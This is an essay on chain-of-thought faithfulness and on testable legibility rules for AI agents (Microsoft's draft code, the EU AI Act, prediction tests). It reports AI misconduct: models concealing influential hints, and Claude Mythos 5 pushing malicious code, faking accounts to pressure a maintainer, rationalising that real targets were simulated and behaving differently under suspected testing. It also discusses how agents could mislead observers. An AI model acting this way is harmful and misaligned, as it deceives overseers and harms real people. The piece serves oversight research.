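Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such reasons in answers to ordinary questions, without planting any tricks. One sign is contradictory answers. A model might say yes both when asked whether folder A is older than folder B and when asked whether B is older than A, and support each answer with a different argument. The arguments can't both be right, and probably neither of them decided the answer. Models trained to reason did better, but their explanations were still not entirely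 faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites a study in which models even denied seeing hints that had affected their answers.

A model's admissions can also depend on who it expects to read them. Anthropic paused the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI at many points, and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see. Anthropic doesn't consider this effect large. More troubling, when the model conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to 2% or less, although it had learned nothing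 new.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Faithfulness is how far an agent's stated reasoning reflects what determined its action. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The score is

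faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer, data attached to the question that seemed to give the correct answer, and a claim that someone had obtained the answer without permission. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation was not evidence that the model had disclosed everything that influenced its answer. Young (2026) describes this study in *Lie to Me* and repeats it on other models.

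Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, which took 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Scoring the same answers another way raised the overall rate to 82.6%. We can therefore conclude little from a faithfulness rate outside the test that produced it, though it can still be useful for comparing models within one test.

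How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that involved unauthorized access to the answers, 53.9% of those that cited a professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those that told the model it had chosen the same answer before. This is partly good news, because overseers most want to hear about rule-breaking. But an agent on a long job constantly reads its own earlier decisions, which is closest to the type of hint that models acknowledged least.

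The variation makes it hard for an auditor to account for influences that agents don't mention. Suppose the auditor finds 70 runs in which the storage agent's reasoning mentions a supplier's advertisement. Advertisements affected about 100 runs if agents mention such influences 69.7% of the time, but nearly 200 if they mention them 35.5% of the time.

Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its final answers. If the finance manager uses a product that hides the chain of thought, she sees only the agent's final message and may miss most of what the developer can read.

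Young's models were current at the start of 2026. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used a different method on 16 frontier models, measuring how often each written step was necessary for the answer. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, steps were necessary less than 18% of the time. In o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason, they were necessary 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. Some of the tasks were as easy as judging whether a film review was positive, which a model may not need written steps to do. The low figures are therefore compatible with the argument that models have to write out their reasoning when a problem is hard enough.

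Buyers of the newest agents have less evidence to rely on. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) reports that outside researchers have tested 18 frontier models, but that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some results, but they measure faithfulness differently. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue reaches the model, so a result for a cue in an exam question may not hold for a cue in an email.

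Reading an agent's reasoning can still be useful despite these experiments. Following a hint takes far less reasoning than working out a complicated plan, so a model has less need to write that reasoning down. A monitor also needs only one warning sign, not a full account of what influenced the agent. If the reasoning includes "delete the contracts before anyone notices", an overseer should act on it. The experiments mainly undermine the inference that an action must be fine because the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

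### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as an exercise. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

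During the exercise, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. If that belief explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. On long jobs, the software running an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

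After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. After all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that researchers were testing its behaviour.

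A company that screened agents by interviewing them would therefore have learned little about what Mythos 5 would do. One possible reason is that a direct question prompts the model to make a judgement it might never make during a job. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't check this without details of the training. The storage agent might likewise tell the finance manager that deleting signed contracts would be wrong, then delete a folder of them at action 300 without considering what was inside. She would learn more by planting contracts in a copy of the files and running the job on it than by asking the agent.

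When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions in three models instead of six. The replays also began partway through an attack, so the model may have been continuing what it had started. To test whether the behaviour was more general, the researchers built 100 simulated exercises with different targets, each starting after some failed attempts at the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer.

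Clear instructions worked better than the model's own judgement. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 corrections, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. In its separate study of the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. An operator who wants an agent to respect a limit should state it outright and may have to repeat it.

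The written reasoning was a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do next, but it was still useful. When runs of the 100 exercises ended without an attack, Mythos 5 had mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to register an account, while Opus 5 had mostly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful. Someone who saw only that neither model had attacked would have considered those runs equally safe, but Mythos 5 might well attack once the obstacle is gone.

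### Actions that suggest the wrong goal

An agent's actions can mislead too, although watching them avoids all these problems with words. Dragan shows that the mathematics that helps a robot arm reveal its goal early can also help it hide that goal. A program that can calculate how likely the true goal will seem to someone watching each path can also find paths that make that goal seem unlikely or suggest a different one.

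The storage example illustrates how much this matters. The finance manager put the probability that an agent would create an "archive" folder at 0.6 if it were archiving the files and 0.02 if it were deleting them, so seeing the folder made her 97% sure that the agent was archiving. Her 0.02 assumed that the agent wasn't trying to influence her. If one deleting agent in ten would create the folder purely to reassure her, that probability rises to 0.118, and she should be only 84% sure of archiving. If every deleting agent would do so, she should be only 37.5% sure of archiving, because the folder would then be slight evidence of deletion.

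An action is therefore good evidence of a goal only if an agent with a different goal would be unlikely to take it. An agent that intends to delete could create a folder and still carry out its task, but it could not do so after giving up permission to delete. If an agent gives up that permission before it starts, the manager has a much better reason to believe it.

The attack on the software project depended on false appearances of this kind. UK AISI's first report on the incident, quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, describes a second account that posed as another person and endorsed the malicious change. This would have looked like ordinary teamwork to the maintainer. UK AISI has also found cases where models reasoned about sabotage but presented their work as benign.

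This doesn't mean that agents that surprise people are usually deceiving them. The agent that searched for circuit boards in a nonexistent fridge, for example, had made a mistake. But requiring agents to behave as people expect would make misleading behaviour easier in one respect, because an agent, or whoever controls it, would know from the rule exactly what will look normal.

### Rewarding the look of clarity

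Developers who want understandable agents could have people rate how clear each run was and train the agent on the ratings. This would reward the agent for seeming to behave clearly as much as for actually doing so.

Suppose the storage agent has taken a risky shortcut. An honest account of it gets 3 points out of 10, because the reviewer dislikes the shortcut. A tidy account that leaves it out gets 8 points if the reviewer is fooled and 0 if not. In the browser-agent study, people caught 13 of 24 errors with the improved display. If reviewers caught omissions at that rate, the tidy account would earn 3.7 points on average, so training would favour it. The honest account scores higher only if reviewers catch more than 62.5% of omissions. The same rating scheme can therefore train an agent to disclose shortcuts or to hide them, depending on how often reviewers catch omissions. OpenAI's sneaky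 prover is some evidence for this, since its wrong solutions became harder for people to detect as training went on.

Rewarding only results isn't a complete answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Although the training didn't reward them for looking good, it didn't reward them for mentioning the hints either.

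Researchers disagree about how far training explains Mythos 5's behaviour. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers, for example, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but projects run by people often contain one. All the invalid reasons they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. Anthropic examined its training data after the PyPI incident and found examples of similarly biased reasoning, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on. The company found no definite cause, though adding more training in good conduct reduced the bias.

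### Checking an explanation

One remedy is for the developer to train the agent to do the job, and to measure how open its reasoning is with tests that never affect the reward. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* points out that comparing faithfulness scores before and after the later stages of training can show whether those stages made the reasoning less faithful. Anthropic measured biased reasoning with a new test kept out of training, and Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest rates.

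It is hard to keep the check separate from training. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the check becomes a kind of reward. Suppose a model with misleading reasoning has a 5% chance of passing by luck. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers would need to replace their tests regularly or let outsiders keep some of them secret.

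The storage service's log is a good check on an agent's claims about what happened, such as how many files the agent moved. Developers can also reward accuracy on such claims fairly safely, since the agent can't improve its score by writing more persuasively. The log doesn't show whether the agent chose Supplier A for its price, though the company can look up whether A was cheaper.

A similar comparison can check how an agent interprets its evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI run one at a time, without the surrounding task. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said the system was real at only about 1% of its actions. The fresh copies had no half-finished plan that might bias their judgement, so a large disagreement could serve as a warning. The comparison wouldn't expose an error that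 the model makes in both situations.

The most direct way to test an agent's stated reasons is to use them to predict what it will do in a situation it hasn't met. If the storage agent says it archives files because nobody has opened them for three years, it should leave a file alone once someone opens it. The company can check this by opening a few files in a test copy and running the job again.

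Anthropic's replays show that such tests can separate a reliable explanation from an unreliable one. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company on the assumption that it was an authorized target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as its stated reasoning would predict. Mythos 5 had justified its actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Evidence that they were real, added just before it committed to uploading the package, raised the share of replays in which it said they were real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

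In July, Anthropic took the model's reasoning at face value and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, after the replays, the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

These tests work less well if a model recognizes them. In UK AISI's 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that researchers were testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would remain in real use.

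## Whether a requirement can be written and tested

A rule that agents must be understandable has to specify who must understand them, what those people must understand, how well, and who checks. Companies and governments have already asked for something similar in several documents. Most of these specify who must understand and what, but none of those discussed here sets a minimum level of understanding.

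### Microsoft's draft code

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models. It runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that it would require models to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes more specific clauses:

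- a model must not obscure its action traces or hide information from human auditors;
- it must announce lasting operations before it runs them;
- when it works alone, it must have an agreed stopping condition, and it may not carry on past that point without new authorization;
- it must fail a task if success would "meaningfully violate" the code.

A program could test the stopping condition by counting the actions an agent takes after it should have stopped. The clause on lasting operations is nearly as easy to test. A company could give the agent 100 jobs that each involve a permanent change, and count how often it announces the change first. But if the storage agent announced "setting lifecycle expiry to 30d", it would pass that test even though the finance manager wouldn't know what the announcement meant. Only the clause about communicating understandably rules this out, and it is hard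 to see how anyone could check that clause without asking people what they understood.

The clause on failing the task is the strictest. If the agent could find no way to cut the bill that it could also explain, it would presumably have to leave the bill unchanged, so staying legible would mean losing the entire value of the job. A manager in a hurry couldn't waive the clause, because the code ranks above the deploying company's policies, which rank above the user's preferences.

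The code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so two features of one product could follow different rules. Microsoft isn't yet training models on the code. It plans to release a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. Microsoft calls the code a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how its models behave now. Hennis advises companies that buy AI to treat the code as evidence of what the vendor intends, not as a control.

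### Reconstructing and understanding

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles in a report on managing the risks of agents, which accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They list legibility separately from auditability. An agent is auditable if someone can reconstruct what it did, and legible if people can understand it.

METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face shows that complete records don't ensure that people can understand what agents did. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, including their raw chain of thought, and that many ran to millions of tokens (the words and parts of words that models process). The agents' improvised message board held another 1.2 million file fragments. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on using AI systems to analyse this material,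 and then had to question whether the AI's account was true. A rule that required only complete records would have been largely satisfied, even though no person could have read them in time.

Under the legibility principle, developers build the explanations, but the company that deploys the agent chooses which consequential decisions the agent should flag as they happen, which is the hardest judgement. Members of China's AI Industry Development Alliance have similarly committed to showing users the whole chain of execution and flagging critical operations.

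A framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, is unusual in explicitly including predictability. It calls for constant improvement in both explainability and predictability, but a duty to keep improving doesn't specify a level below which an agent fails. The Singapore Consensus has no enforcement behind it either, since it sets out research priorities, not policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI ask for parts of such a requirement in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that because Claude works so fast, it may have to take active steps to let people oversee its work. OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec say agents should stay within an agreed scope and tell users about side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse. Both companies use these documents to shape their models, which Microsoft doesn't yet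 do with its code. But each developer largely judges for itself whether its models comply.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the force of law, but its main rules on understanding cover only "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. Bengio and colleagues explain that Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken".

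None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU has delayed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that not every agent is high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

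These articles would therefore almost certainly not apply to the storage agent. They could apply if the same company told the same agent to rank job applicants, because employment is another of the eight areas. The company might also take on the duties of a provider, which are heavier than a user's, because it had changed the system's purpose. With a highly general agent, someone could make that change with a one-sentence instruction, without knowing about the Act.

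Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that hold less well for agents. The first is that one can say at deployment where a system begins and ends, but an agent can write new tools as it works. The second is that a system's risks stay fairly stable, but an agent's risks change with every permission it receives. The third is that roles are clear, but one company may supply the storage agent's model, another its harness, and the IT department its access to the files. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems under regular human direction better than systems meant to work largely alone.

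This criticism seems right about Article 13, which concerns output. An agent that takes 1,881 actions has no single output to interpret, and a company could interpret the final report without being able to follow how the agent got there. Article 14 fits better than the criticism suggests, at least for agents that pause before important steps, because a person can then consider a particular decision and refuse it. It also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could ask for more oversight of agents without a new law.

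Enforcement may be the weaker part. Most providers of high-risk systems in the eight areas will assess their own compliance, though national authorities can step in. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's role in setting standards could weaken the rules, and that governments lack the expertise and money to police agents.

| Text | Who must understand | What | How well | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
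| Microsoft's draft code | People in general, and human auditors | Messages, action traces, lasting operations | No level | Microsoft, or buyers who run their own tests |
| Legibility principle of Bengio and colleagues | Deployers, operators, users, affected outsiders | Plans, choice of tools, reasoning | No level | Nobody; it is guidance |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents | Users and overseers | The agent's work and its side effects | No level | Mainly the developer |
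| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Companies using the system, their overseers, some affected people | Output, abilities and limits, reasons for some decisions | "Sufficiently", "properly" | Mostly the provider, then national authorities |

### Testing whether people can predict an agent

A pass mark needs something to measure, and one candidate is how well people can predict what an agent will do. A test could work like this:

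1. Take records of an agent's runs and cut each one off just before a choice that matters.
2. Show what remains to people who resemble the intended overseers.
3. Ask them what the agent is trying to do, what it will do next, and what will have changed for good once it has finished.
4. Have them spread 100% across the possible answers, including "something else", and score them against what the agent did.
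5. Repeat this in environments where they have never seen the agent work.

The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, suits step 4. It takes the probability the person gave each possible answer, subtracts 1 if that answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares each result, and adds up the squares. Complete confidence in the right answer scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores 2. People get the best score on average by stating what they really believe.

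Suppose the question is what will happen to the 40,000 old files, and people answer as follows (the percentages are invented):

| Plan and observer | Archive | Delete | Something else | What happens | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving files one by one, finance manager | 90% | 5% | 5% | Archive | 0.015 |
| Script, finance manager | 40% | 40% | 20% | Archive | 0.56 |
| Script, programmer | 95% | 3% | 2% | Archive | 0.004 |
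| Retention change, finance manager | 60% | 20% | 20% | Delete | 1.04 |

Someone who gave each answer a probability of one third would score 0.67. With the script, the finance manager does only slightly better than that, so she has learned almost nothing from watching. With the retention change she does much worse, because she takes "retention: 30 days" to mean that the service will keep the files safe. The test therefore distinguishes an agent that leaves its overseer uninformed from one that misleads her. Asking her whether the agent seemed clear would not reveal that difference. The gap between her score and the programmer's is also a reason for any rule to specify the observer.

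Asking people to predict only the next step would give a very different ranking. Anyone could guess that the agent will report that it has finished after changing the setting. When it moves files one by one, a person who always answers "the same again" is right nearly every time, whatever the agent is trying to do. Testers should therefore choose moments when the agent could plausibly have done something else. They should also give the most weight to the question about permanent effects, because the manager needs to know about these on day 1 and can't undo them by day 31.

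The retention plan poses another problem, because testers would have almost nothing to show people before its one important action except the agent's announcement of what it is about to do. Testers could therefore run two versions of the test, one with the actions alone and one with the agent's explanations added. People who think the behaviour itself must be understandable would set a pass mark for the first version, and people who would settle for readable records and reasoning would set one for the second. Testers would need to include some runs where the explanation is wrong, because otherwise people could do very well by believing everything they read.

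### What earlier prediction tests found

Roboticists have run tests much like this since Dragan and Srinivasa asked people to stop a video once they could name a robot's goal. Researchers have also tested whether people can predict what software will do, but mostly for single answers rather than long runs of actions. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five ways of explaining a model's classifications and found clear evidence in very few cases that an explanation helped people predict the model. People's ratings of the explanations didn't indicate which ones helped. A rule that relied on user satisfaction surveys could therefore reward explanations that don't help people predict the system.

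In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people generalize from what they have seen a language model do. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks, in which people saw how a model had answered one question and judged whether it would get another right. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to trust them with, because people overestimated what else the models could do. The same may well happen with agents.

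An experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues shows why step 5 is needed. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. In the first attempt, it lost money and sold metal cubes below cost. With newer models and a second agent acting as chief executive, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Someone who had watched it carefully in Anthropic's offices would have had little reason to predict that it would order live fish. If observers predict an agent well in a familiar environment and badly in a new one, they have learned only its habits in the familiar one, and a certificate based on their first score would be poor evidence of how well they could predict the agent elsewhere.

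### Who runs the test, and on how much

Suppose the pass mark is that 90% of people correctly foresee any permanent loss, and 95 out of 100 do. An agent whose true rate was exactly 90% would still get 95 or more about 6% of the time. Judgements from the same person, or about the same run, also tend to be right or wrong together, so a serious test would need more than 100 judgements. If 20 people each judged 50 records, at three minutes per judgement, the test would take 50 hours of people's time. A large developer could easily afford that for every release, but not every customer could afford it for every new use.

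Using recordings also removes the need to stage a test, which matters because an agent may behave differently if it recognizes one. People can make their predictions from records of the agent's ordinary work instead. However, strangers would then see real users' emails and files unless someone removed the private details first.

A developer that chose its own recordings could pick the easy ones, so somebody else should draw the sample. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. They note that independent researchers discovered only recently that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May. Outsiders can evidently find important problems, but it can take them months when they have to start from the damage. An auditor with access to the action records could draw a random sample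 every month.

Even a fair test measures only whether people can predict an agent when they are asked to and are paying attention. In ordinary work they often aren't paying attention, and a larger sample would not correct for this. A poor score is therefore stronger evidence against an agent than a good score is in its favour.

### Asking for more when more is at stake

People don't need to predict every action of an agent that sorts holiday photos. Bengio and colleagues recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. They quote Singapore's government framework for agents, which lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set themselves. OpenAI took a similar approach with its early browser agent, Operator, which asked users to confirm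 actions with real consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

Rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose it costs $2 of the finance manager's time to read and understand an announcement. If one file move in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $5 to fix, the expected loss per move is a twentieth of a cent, so she shouldn't read announcements of file moves. If one retention change in 200 destroys something worth $20,000, the expected loss per change is $100. Even if reading the announcement prevents only a tenth of such losses, it is worth $10.

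For the storage agent, a graded rule could follow OpenAI's 2023 proposals and require only a record for moving files and approval for immediate deletion. It would add that the person approving must first say correctly what will be lost. For the retention change, which is hard to classify under those proposals, the rule might require an announcement to everyone who keeps files there, giving the date on which the files will disappear. The prediction test would apply only to the announcements, which would make it far cheaper to run. An operative clause could read: "Before an agent makes a change that nobody can reverse, it must announce what will be lost and when, in words that nine in ten of those affected can correctly restate, as measured by an independent tester." This clause answers all four questions, although lawyers would dispute what "nobody can reverse" means.

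Somebody still has to decide which actions are high-stakes, and an agent may not detect that an old folder contains signed contracts. An agent can also stay below a threshold by accident. If a rule applies to any deletion of more than 1,000 files, an agent that works in batches of 1,000 could delete 40,000 files in 40 batches without triggering it. Thresholds therefore have to apply to the total effect over a day or a whole job, not to each action.

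Bengio and colleagues would also let companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible for repeated work of the same kind, but 10,000 safe file moves are poor evidence that an agent will delete files safely. A new model behind the same product name should also have to prove its reliability again. People can still oversee an agent after approval is relaxed. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

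### How a vague duty turns into paperwork

One of Microsoft's general principles for responsible AI is that "AI systems should be understandable". Hardly anyone would object to this and almost every product would meet it, because it doesn't specify who has to understand what. If the law imposed a duty in those words, a company would probably respond as companies usually do, by writing a document, having someone approve it and keeping it in case a regulator asks. Even if the document were accurate, it wouldn't make the finance manager any more likely to notice that her colleague's contracts were about to disappear.

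More detail doesn't necessarily prevent this. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposed standard, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines a summary of the agent's plan, a trace of each tool's inputs and outputs, and indicators of whether the agent complied with policy. Such a packet would be useful to an investigator. But if an agent runs 300 times a day and each packet is two pages long, the company produces 600 pages a day that nobody will read. The compliance indicators also resemble the green ticks that seemed to make people more confident in wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attackers exploiting these weaknesses by wearing reviewers out with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

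A precise requirement can also fail, because developers will optimize for whatever the test measures. If the score depends on the first few steps of a run, agents may learn to start with steps that look informative. Asking about the run's effects would make this harder, because an agent can't change them by rearranging its first steps.

A regulator who suspects that a company is only producing paperwork can check by taking 20 announcements that the finance manager approved last month, hiding the outcomes, and asking the manager to say from each one what would happen to the files.
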